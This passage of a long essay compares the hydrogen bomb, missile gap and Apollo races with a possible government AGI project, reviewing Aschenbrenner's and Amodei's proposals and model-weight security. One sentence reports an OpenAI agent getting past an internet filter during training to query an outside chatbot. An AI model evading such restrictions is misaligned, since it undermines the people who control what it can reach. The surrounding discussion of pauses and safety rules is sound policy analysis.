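| May 1951 | George (US) | 225 kilotons | Showed that an atomic bomb could ignite a small amount of fusion fuel |
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 megatons | First full test of the Teller–Ulam design, in a device too bulky to use as a weapon |
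| 12 August 1953 | "Joe 4" (USSR) | A few hundred kilotons | Got part of its energy from fusion, but could not be scaled up like Mike |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Used a design that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft |
| November 1955 | First Soviet superbomb | A few megatons | Used a design comparable to the American one |

Joe 4 was a large boosted atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union did not test a design corresponding to Mike until three years after the Americans did. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) therefore rejects the conclusion, based on counting Joe 4 as a hydrogen bomb, that the Soviet Union was only nine months behind and that Truman had acted just in time.

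### The test ban proposed in 1952

Before the Mike test, some of the government's advisers looked for a way to keep both countries from testing a hydrogen bomb. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel on disarmament that included Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same, and then see whether the Soviets kept their word.

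The Soviet government's refusal to allow foreign inspection had blocked most earlier proposals. Bush's test ban did not need inspection, because nobody could hide an explosion of several megatons. Fermi and Rabi had suggested the same kind of detection three years before Bush. The advisory committee had said in 1949 that nobody could be sure the weapon worked without testing it, so a country that kept the ban would lack a proven bomb however much secret research it did.

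Bush offered the idea only as an illustration. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that a ban without inspectors would undermine the United States' insistence that verification come first in any disarmament agreement. Those present agreed that the idea deserved careful study. The panel later urged the government to postpone Mike, but senior officials refused, and the test went ahead three days before the presidential election. Bush testified at Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954 that the test had ruled out the only kind of agreement he thought the Soviet Union might then have accepted.

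Easy detection did not solve every problem with the proposal. Under a ban, either side could have secretly prepared a device to test whenever it chose to break the ban. The two governments would also have had to agree on what counted as a hydrogen bomb, since boosters and devices such as Joe 4 also used some fusion. The United States had already carried out two fusion experiments in 1951, so Stalin might have seen the offer as an attempt to freeze an American lead. But the United States would have risked little beyond a delay by asking, and because nobody asked, the Soviet answer remains unknown.

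### York's counterfactual

York later directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, which the government founded in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb. His 1975 article and his 1976 book *The Advisors* examine how much security the United States would have lost by following the advisory committee's advice.

York thought that, at best, American restraint would have delayed the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and that they might have agreed to stop it because they took arms control more seriously than Truman and Stalin. He put the chance of this well below 50 percent. But he considered the possible benefit large enough to justify a small risk, so in the rest of his argument he tries to measure that risk.

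To do so he assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. In his scenario, it tests Joe 4 in 1953, as it did in reality. By then the United States has also tested King, a 500-kiloton atomic bomb that used no fusion. The physicist Hans Bethe had originally proposed King as a substitute for the Super, and the United States really did test it, in November 1952. The United States can therefore match Joe 4. But debris from the Soviet test shows that it used fusion, and the United States responds with a crash programme of its own.

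In York's "worst plausible alternative world", the Soviet Union still tests its first superbomb in November 1955. If the American programme takes as long as the real one did after Truman's decision, the United States tests its equivalent of Mike in April 1956. York expected the programme to go somewhat faster, because scientists would have had better computers, three more years of theory and the results of the booster tests. He put the American test between September 1955 and April 1956, at most a few months after the Soviet one. Building a large number of weapons after a first test usually takes several years, and the United States had the greater capacity to produce them. It also had over 2,000 nuclear weapons in 1955, compared with about 200 for the Soviet Union.

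York thought a longer Soviet delay more likely. Soviet scientists had learned from the Mike test that a far better design existed, and the test's fallout may have given them clues to how that design worked. Without Mike, he argued, they would probably have taken until 1957 or 1958, well after the Americans.

This part of his argument is weaker than the rest. Soviet scientists seem to have learned little from the fallout. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bombs, recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the Mike test to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. The news that a ten-megaton explosion was possible may still have spurred them on. But York's main conclusion does not depend on a delay, since he thought the United States would have been safe even if the Soviet test had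 come on schedule.

York was also writing with hindsight. In January 1950 Truman could not know that the Soviet superbomb was nearly six years away, or that a 500-kiloton atomic bomb would work. A president who feared a Soviet superbomb by 1952 had more reason to hurry than York's dates suggest. But the advisory committee had made the central point without hindsight when it wrote that existing American bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Super.

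### What Stalin would have made of restraint

Sakharov disagreed with Teller about much else, but thought American academics had treated Teller unfairly over the hydrogen bomb. According to EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he believed the Soviet leadership would have seen any American refusal to develop the bomb as either "a clever feint" or stupidity. In either case, he thought, it would have avoided the supposed trap and immediately exploited the mistake.

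Sakharov was close to the Soviet programme and had no obvious reason to flatter Teller. But he did not make Stalin's decisions, and he was describing how Stalin would have reacted to an offer that nobody made. The dates still support his account. Both countries began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950, and Soviet physicists had been studying the weapon for years, so the Soviet effort was not simply a response to Truman's order. The premise that a rival was already racing was close to the truth here, as it had not been for most of the war with Germany. If Sakharov was right, the majority's hope of setting an example had almost no chance while Stalin lived.

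Sakharov's testimony shows that American restraint would probably not have stopped Stalin, but this does not refute York, who had already assumed that the Soviet Union would go ahead. York asked how much worse off the United States would have been in that case. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, holding back while a rival races is by far the worst outcome. By York's dates, it was hardly worse for the United States in 1950 than a race between both sides. When the difference is that small, racing brings little extra protection, and even a small chance of mutual restraint can be worth the risk.

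The course of the race also counts against the premise that the winner gains a decisive advantage. For three years after Mike, only the United States had tested a true superbomb. In that time it could not make the Soviet Union leave eastern Europe, and the Korean War ended with the country still divided near the line where the fighting had begun. Supporters of Truman's decision can reply that the bomb was meant to deter the Soviet Union rather than dominate it. Deterrence is a good reason to want such a weapon eventually, but it does not require getting one first.

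The United States could have waited fairly safely. It already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate, and its aircraft could detect a Soviet test within days, while the Soviet Union would have needed years after a test to build an arsenal. A government with a weaker deterrent, or with a rival that could use a new weapon before anyone noticed it, would have had much more to fear from coming second.

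## Sputnik, the missile gap and the Apollo programme

The next race with the Soviet Union was over rockets, which could carry a hydrogen bomb between continents in about half an hour. In August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket of the same type. Two months later the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on live television.

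*Moonshot*, an economic study of the space race (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), reports that the American government had known a Soviet launch was coming. President Dwight Eisenhower did not want an all-out race in response. In 1958 his administration put military uses of space under the new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which later ran the Strategic Computing Initiative, the AI programme of the 1980s. Most of the rest went to NASA, a new civilian agency. When the next president, John F. Kennedy, wanted a spectacular project in space, he could therefore give it to NASA rather than to the Army, which Roosevelt had put in charge of building the atomic bomb.

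### The missile gap

Sputnik persuaded many Americans that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. The inference was reasonable but wrong. As Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, the Soviet rocket was a poor weapon because it needed a massive launch site, and the Soviets deployed it at only one operational location while they developed smaller missiles. The United States deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959 and was ahead by 1961 at the latest.

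American analysts could watch Soviet missile tests, but they could not see most of the places where the missiles might be deployed, so they had to guess how many there were. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. He was bluffing, but the CIA accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. The estimates also tended to serve the interests of whoever made them. In 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA's figure fell in between, but all of these estimates were too high. British analysts came closer to the truth with very similar raw intelligence, so the American errors came from bad assumptions as well as a lack of evidence.

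The error was hard to correct because the agencies had to photograph every likely area to show that the Soviet Union had few missile sites. U-2 spy planes could not cover that much ground, and Eisenhower stopped their flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement. In August 1960 the first fully successful spy satellite returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev had very few working ICBMs.

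In June 1961 the official American estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet long-range missile launchers, which a memo of 6 September in the State Department's records called "probably too high". Later in September the intelligence agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has since published. Air Force intelligence dissented and counted about 50. It would be harder to show that China has no crash programme for AGI, because satellites can photograph a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

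John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the missile gap. *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* accuses him of lying, because CIA briefers and Eisenhower had both told him there was no gap. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in early 1961 that any gap heavily favoured the United States, and Kennedy then said it was too soon to judge. Kennedy had reason to doubt his campaign claim, but it is probably too strong to say he knew it was false, since the CIA itself believed the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers until the summer of 1961.

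The American build-up continued after the correction. Kennedy's administration ordered about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the new American ICBM. Khrushchev's bluff had helped provoke this build-up, which left the Soviet Union further behind. The September estimate had also found 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe from Soviet territory but not the United States. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles of this kind to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, and the crisis that followed brought both countries close to nuclear war.

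### Choosing a race that America could win

In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed days later. Kennedy asked his advisers for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win", as quoted in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket engineer, recommended a Moon landing. A landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so their head start would matter little. On 25 May Kennedy asked the country to land a man on the Moon and bring him home before the end of the decade.

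The United States, which was behind, had therefore picked a goal distant enough to give it time to catch up. In a private meeting in November 1962, which was recorded, Kennedy told NASA's head, James Webb, that he was "not that interested in space" and that the point was to beat the Soviets. Apollo was a race by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, which depends on motive.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* attributes support for both programmes to a perceived threat that the government could turn into one concrete goal. NASA's budget rose from 0.9% of federal spending in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966, and it passed 0.7% of GDP in the mid-1960s. Apollo alone peaked at the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, but at a larger share of federal spending (2.2%, compared with 1%). Apollo cost $25.8 billion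 between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. In 1965, NASA had 34,300 employees and its contractors employed another 376,700 people.

### The Soviet programme and the offer to go together

When Kennedy committed the United States in 1961 to beating the Soviet Union to the Moon, the Soviet government had not approved a programme to land anyone there. Soviet rocket engineers wanted one, but the government enjoyed the publicity from cheaper firsts in space.

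Kennedy also tried more than once to call off the race. In Vienna in June 1961, he suggested to Khrushchev that their countries go to the Moon together, and Khrushchev replied that disarmament had to come first. On 20 September 1963, weeks after the two countries had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, Kennedy proposed a joint lunar expedition in a speech to the United Nations. He asked why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition. Cost was probably one reason for his proposal, because members of Congress had begun to attack Apollo's budget.

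The Soviet government gave no formal answer. Many of Apollo's supporters in Congress had voted for it to beat the Soviets, and legislators barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent. Kennedy ordered NASA on 12 November to prepare detailed proposals for cooperation, but he was assassinated ten days later. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, did not press the idea, and Khrushchev lost power in October 1964.

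Khrushchev's son Sergei said decades later that his father first refused the offer because American engineers working with Soviet rockets would have found out how few missiles the country had. He said his father was ready to accept by late 1963. This is weak evidence, because it is one man's memory of private talks. But it fits what satellites had shown, and it suggests that a government that exaggerates its strength will find it harder to accept an offer that requires openness.

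The Soviet government approved its own Moon landing programme in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. It publicly denied that it was racing and kept the details secret until about 1990. Some American critics of Apollo believed the denials and said that NASA was racing against nobody. That had been true in 1961, but it no longer was by the second half of the decade, when American satellites had photographed the launch pads for a giant new rocket, the N1. The American decision to race had helped bring about the Soviet programme that was supposed to justify it.

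### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their sealed spacecraft on the launch pad when a fire broke out and killed all three. The review board thought an electrical fault had probably started the fire but never identified which one. According to BTW Media, the board named six conditions that led to the disaster: a sealed cabin full of pressurised oxygen, large amounts of combustible material, vulnerable wiring, vulnerable plumbing containing flammable coolant, poor means of escape, and poor provision for rescue.

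The people in charge had not thought the test was dangerous, because the rocket carried no fuel. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, reports that the safety office saw this as the key finding. As a result, nobody had put in place the precautions that a hazardous test normally required. A Senate committee, whose report NASA has republished, noted that the danger of fire in pure oxygen was well documented. It blamed "overconfidence and complacency" after years of tests in pure oxygen without such an accident.

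These findings do not directly link the fire to the race. Complacency can grow in a programme with no deadline, and NASA had used pure oxygen before Kennedy chose the Moon. But the crew were due to launch on 21 February, less than four weeks after the test, and people inside the programme blamed the pace. Gene Kranz, a flight director, recalled telling his staff after the fire that they had been too eager to keep to the schedule and had ignored problems they saw every day. The fire is therefore moderate evidence that haste made Apollo less safe, and strong evidence that a long run of successes can lead people to overlook a known danger.

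NASA suspended crewed flights. It redesigned the hatch so that astronauts could open it in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and replaced the pure oxygen used on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. The next crew, on Apollo 7, launched in October 1968, nearly 20 months after the date set for Grissom's flight. Work on the Moon rocket continued in the meantime, including its first test flights, which carried no crew, so the programme as a whole was delayed less than the crewed flights were. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the end of the decade.

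Supporters of racing can fairly cite the response to the Apollo 1 fire as a case in which a programme stopped for safety and still won. But Apollo had advantages that another race might lack. The accident was impossible to miss, it killed three people rather than thousands, and engineers could find and remove the conditions behind it. Kennedy's deadline also left some time to spare, and the Soviet programme was further behind than NASA could be sure of at the time.

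NASA kept taking risks after the fire. In August 1968, with the lunar lander late and reports that the Soviets might soon send a crew around the Moon, NASA began planning to send Apollo 8 into lunar orbit that December. Apollo 8 was the first crewed flight of the Moon rocket, which had suffered serious engine trouble on its previous flight, but the mission succeeded. The Soviets took greater risks with less money. In April 1967 they launched Soyuz 1 despite known faults, and its pilot, Vladimir Komarov, died when the parachute failed. They also chose not to build a stand for testing the N1's complete 30-engine first stage. All four N1 launches failed, and the government abandoned the landing programme in 1974.

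### What happened after the landing

Spending on Apollo had peaked in 1966, as work moved from development to production, and winning the race to the Moon removed the main reason to restore it. NASA cancelled three planned landings. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and the agency stated in its budget proposal the next year that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money. NASA's share of federal spending fell to 1.92% in 1970 and stayed between about 0.75% and 1% from 1975 to the end of the century. It was about 0.35% in 2025, according to The Planetary Society. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) describes NASA's current return to the Moon as funded like "a casual stroll turned into a jog".

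The United States was sensible to stop paying for Apollo once the programme had met Kennedy's goal, and the landings already made did not depend on later budgets. A government that built AGI, by contrast, would have to keep it secure and under control for as long as it ran, and public support based on beating a rival might not last that long.

### Apollo as a model for AI

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that if the United States starts a national AGI programme, it should copy Apollo. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They think secrecy and military control would destroy the trust people need before they will use AI, and they cite nuclear power, which Americans came to associate with bombs. Apollo was open and civilian, and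 it trained thousands of students. Chessen and Martell also expect a peaceful, scientific programme to provoke China less than a secret one. They want the programme to spread AI through schools, small businesses and hospitals, pay for research that companies neglect, protect models from theft and expand the supply of electricity. They put the cost at about $100 billion a year, less than companies already spend on AI. They base that figure on Apollo's share of GDP, 0.4%, which it reached only at its peak.

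Openness is the best-supported part of their case. Apollo showed that a government can run a huge, urgent project in public, with Congress and the press watching, and still finish first. Outsiders could also read the findings of the investigation into its worst accident, which would have been much harder if the programme had been secret. But openness did not keep the Soviets out of the race, and a public, civilian goal probably made losing more embarrassing for them.

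Their claim about technical by-products is weaker. In the American Economic Review version of their study, Kantor and Whalley (2025) call the economic effects of the Moon programme "only modest". They compared industries and counties that had skills relevant to space before 1958 with others that did not. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, reports that NASA's contractors often increased their employment and investment by 35% to 50%, but that other industries nearby showed little sign of benefiting. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The study covers manufacturing, so it would miss gains in fields such as software or university research. Even so, it gives little support for justifying a moonshot by its side effects.

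Apollo also had a clear end point, and the government was its only customer. The Congressional Research Service contrasts it with federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, which had several, sometimes conflicting, aims and had to produce things that private buyers wanted. By 2008 the energy programme had cost more than Apollo, $118 billion against $98 billion in 2008 dollars, and most observers considered it less successful. Chessen and Martell's programme, with its schools, hospitals, power stations and safety research, looks more like the energy programme than Apollo.

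The greatest difference between the Moon race and a race to AGI is in the consequences of losing. The Soviet Union lost prestige in 1969, but it kept its nuclear weapons and its independence and went on to build space stations. NASA could keep its astronauts on the ground for 20 months because coming second would have humiliated the United States without threatening its survival. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would find such a pause much harder to accept.

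Chessen and Martell call the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology whose value depends on how widely a country uses it. If they are right, the comparison with Apollo is more apt, but the case for giving AGI wartime priority is much weaker.

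## Aschenbrenner's proposal for a government AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the kind of weapon that Chessen and Martell doubt AGI will be. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that is still the fullest case for a national project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he also launched a fund to invest in AGI. He therefore stood to gain if investors came to share his views, which is a reason to check his forecasts. They include enough dates and figures for readers to do so.

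### From trend lines to AGI

The first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, extrapolates two trends. The computing power used to train the most capable models had been roughly tripling every year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate. Together, these trends increase what Aschenbrenner calls effective compute about tenfold a year. He adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", or removing obvious limits on what a trained model can do, for example by letting it reason step by step or use a computer.

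Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of between 30,000 and a million from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He compares the change in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow by another factor of 100,000 by the end of 2027, and thought this could plausibly produce a system able to do all the work of an AI researcher, which is his test for AGI.

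The factor of 100,000 is somewhat generous. Aschenbrenner's two trends give a factor of only 10,000 over four years, and the rest requires a computing cluster costing over $100 billion, which he calls plausible rather than very likely. His inference from computing power to ability is weaker still, because no measured scale puts a schoolchild halfway between a toddler and a researcher. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner admits large margins of error. Developers might run out of good text to train on, or unhobbling might stall and leave them with expert chatbots that cannot work alone.

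### From AGI to superintelligence

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calculates that the chips available by 2027 could run automated researchers equivalent to perhaps 100 million people. He thinks these researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one, and that superintelligence could follow AGI within a year.

The most important of the several objections he takes seriously is that AI researchers have to run experiments, and a million times as many researchers would still share the same chips. He therefore claims only a tenfold speed-up, which he thinks is possible because automated researchers would make fewer mistakes, choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. He also describes a slower path, in case the last part of a researcher's job is hard to automate. On that path AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, by at least three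 times in 2027–28 and by at least ten times in 2028–29.

Another objection is that the acceleration might not last, because ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner answers with a rough calculation. Algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. A further 100-fold gain would let the laboratory run 100 times as many automated researchers, but it would need only ten times as many to make the next gain, so progress could sustain itself.

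This calculation attributes all the progress to researchers. By his own figures, the computing power used for training also grew about 100-fold in those four years, and some of the discoveries must have depended on it. Nobody could multiply the world's chips by 100 in a year. He replies that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. That helps more with small experiments than with the large runs needed to test whether a method works at full scale. His friend James Bradbury asked him why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to the leading models if extra research effort matters so much. Academics probably lack the computing power, which suggests that the bottleneck is more serious than Aschenbrenner allows.

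### From superintelligence to military dominance

*The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive.

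He believes this would hold even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.

The Gulf War does not support this part of the argument, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. To disarm a nuclear power safely, an attacker must find or stop almost every warhead, and be confident before it strikes that it can. It also has to build the drones and interceptors, and its rival may see the factories going up and act before the weapons are ready. Aschenbrenner concedes that both sides would have strong incentives to strike first. So even if superintelligence eventually gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the owner might have to survive a very dangerous period before using it.

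### The Project

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner describes the organisation he expects. Between late 2026 and 2028, after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories, the US government takes charge. The leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing companies. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

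Aschenbrenner has in mind something looser than nationalisation, closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, although he does not rule out putting researchers on the military payroll. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, nevertheless describes the proposal as the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to act as a check, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leading officials. Companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

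He also wants two circles of allies. The inner circle would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members, and would share the work under an agreement like the one Roosevelt and Churchill made on the atomic bomb in 1943. Members of the outer circle, which could include non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules.

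Aschenbrenner favours government control partly because he thinks superintelligence could give a company's chief executive enough power to overthrow the government, and he trusts courts, elections and military law more than a company's board. Critics fear that a president with sole command of superintelligence could be just as dangerous. His main arguments, though, are about theft and time, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

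### Can only a state protect the weights?

*Lock Down the Labs* warns that if China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, the American lead would vanish. In 2024, Aschenbrenner worried even more about algorithmic secrets, the ideas that make training more efficient. He thought these could soon be worth as much as having a cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and that one person could pass on the essentials in an hour's conversation.

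Companies have too little reason to protect their models from theft. A laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown for the sake of security may lose customers to a less careful competitor, though the country would gain if every laboratory accepted it. Companies also lack the legal power to take some security measures. A government can vet staff intrusively, imprison people who leak, station guards at data centres and draw on its own intelligence agencies. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that only something like a government project could push the odds below 10%.

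The usual scale for AI model security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. It defines five levels by the attackers each would probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional hackers working alone, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates and most insiders. Level 4 stops the ordinary operations of the most capable states. Level 5 stops those states' highest-priority operations, which might involve a thousand people and up to $1 billion. The RAND researchers thought nobody could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

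Google DeepMind uses a similar scale, from 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner reports that the company placed itself at 0 in 2024, although he thought it was perhaps the most secure of the AI labs.

Security has improved since then, but not to the level he called for. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted protections meant to stop most criminals, and said they did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, written the year after RAND's report, found that AI companies were still far from security that could withstand a state. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said about 40 people from across the industry were trying to make level 5 possible for American laboratories within three years. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and sent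 queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Although this was not a theft, a laboratory that cannot reliably control what its own systems send out would struggle against a foreign intelligence service.

Aschenbrenner is probably right that private companies cannot, on their own, stop a determined state from stealing their model weights, but it does not follow that government should merge the companies or direct their research. Lockheed Martin guards secret aircraft designs under government rules and remains a private company. A law could require every frontier laboratory to reach the same level of security, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage, and intelligence agencies could help them do it. These measures would also make sense for a country that did not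 want to race, since terrorists could steal the weights too.

Government control doesn't guarantee protection against spies either. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall spied from inside the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Strict security also slows research. Aschenbrenner thinks a country is better off with secure research at 90% of full speed than with faster research that its rivals can steal. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that protection against states will greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. It also warns that an attacker can cause a catastrophe through sabotage, without stealing anything.

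Aschenbrenner overstates what secrecy achieved in the 1940s. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists, whose own graphite measurements were wrong, turned to heavy water, and Aschenbrenner says this doomed their bomb effort. The switch may well have slowed their reactor work, but it was not the main reason Germany turned down a crash programme in 1942.

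### Would the leader spend its lead?

Aschenbrenner answers the objection that racing makes people careless by arguing that the United States should move fast early so that it can slow down later. He agrees that a close race would be extremely dangerous. If the United States were only two months ahead of China, he expects it would rush through the intelligence explosion with no margin for safety. With a two-year lead, it could use part of that lead for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical point or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research.

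This argument is a better reason to merge the laboratories than the one about theft. When American companies release their flagship models within days of one another, none has much of a lead to give up, even if the United States is far ahead of China. A single national project would face only foreign rivals. The companies could instead agree to pause together, but they would need a way to trust one another and perhaps an exemption from competition law.

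A national project would still have to know how far ahead it was. American intelligence misjudged Soviet progress on both the first Soviet atomic bomb and the missile gap. A government would not dare to pause if it underestimated its lead, and might lose the race by pausing if it overestimated it. Aschenbrenner also imagines officials considering a three-month delay after ambiguous safety tests, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. He admits he is not confident that a government would handle this well.

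Aschenbrenner's own premises make a pause harder. He argues that a lead of a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. If so, a leader that paused for six months could lose everything it raced for. A two-year lead would normally be enough to absorb that delay. But if the rival had automated its own research by then and was progressing ten times as fast as before, it would make about five years of ordinary progress in those six months. The leader would therefore feel the most pressure to continue just when Aschenbrenner wants it to stop. If a few months matter less than he argues, pausing is safer, but there is also less reason to race.

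The historical programmes give little reassurance that a government AGI project would slow down if it needed to. The Manhattan Project did not slow down in November 1944, when the Americans learned that they were far ahead of Germany, though they were still at war with Japan. NASA did stop crewed flights, but only after the Apollo 1 fire, a disaster that nobody could deny.

A government could make a pause more likely by setting the conditions for one in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, reports at regular intervals and after large increases in computing power, and protection for staff who disagree. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. These rules would help most with subtle warnings that people in a hurry tend to explain away. They would do less to restrain a president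 who believed a rival was about to win, since whoever commands a secret project can usually change its rules.

A lead therefore has some value, because it gives its holder the option of being careful. To show that racing for a lead makes the world safer, Aschenbrenner would also have to show that the leader would probably use that option, and that the race would not reduce safety by more than the pause restored. He gives good reasons for wanting a lead, but says little about what would make a government use it to slow down.

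### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a related strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Its remaining rivals would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing.

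Aschenbrenner also supports chip controls and an alliance. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer to share the benefits of superintelligence with China and promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits on the technology. He thinks a treaty before then would be unstable, because either side could gain a decisive lead by secretly breaking it. The arms control agreements of the 1980s were safer, he argues, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither gained much by cheating.

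The main difference is who builds the AI. Amodei's strategy does not need a government to merge the laboratories or move researchers to a secure site. Companies, including his own, could keep competing while governments controlled the chip supply and made the alliances. That avoids putting the whole technology under a single command. But it divides the coalition's lead among competing firms, so no one can use that lead to work on safety unless governments or the firms themselves arrange a joint slowdown. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to pace itself.

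The two men also want the lead for somewhat different reasons. Amodei's essay is mostly about the good that AI could do, and he presents the coalition as a way for democracies to set the terms on which the world gets those benefits. Aschenbrenner wants that too, but he also needs the lead to give time to solve the problem of controlling AI.

Under both plans, a coalition would offer a rival a bargain while seeking the power to overwhelm it. To accept, the Chinese government would have to believe that the coalition would keep its promises after it no longer needed to. Otherwise, China would have good reason to speed up its own work, or to sabotage the coalition's, before the offer arrived.

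### Is a government project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that governments will take over AGI development, whether or not anyone likes it. In July 2024 the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied that an AI Manhattan Project was not inevitable, even if AI became essential to military power. Electricity, aircraft and the internet all transformed war, but the US government never gathered the people working on them into one secret programme. The atomic bomb was the exception, so a technology's military importance alone is not enough reason to expect another Manhattan Project.

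A defender of Aschenbrenner can point out that frontier AI, unlike electricity, depends on a small number of giant data centres and on files that a government can try to keep secret, much as the bomb depended on enriched uranium. That gives the state something to seize and a reason to guard it. But officials could get much of what they wanted without a takeover, by offering a company protection from spies in exchange for a say in its decisions. And if they waited until AI was plainly dangerous, too many companies and countries might already have it for a takeover to help.

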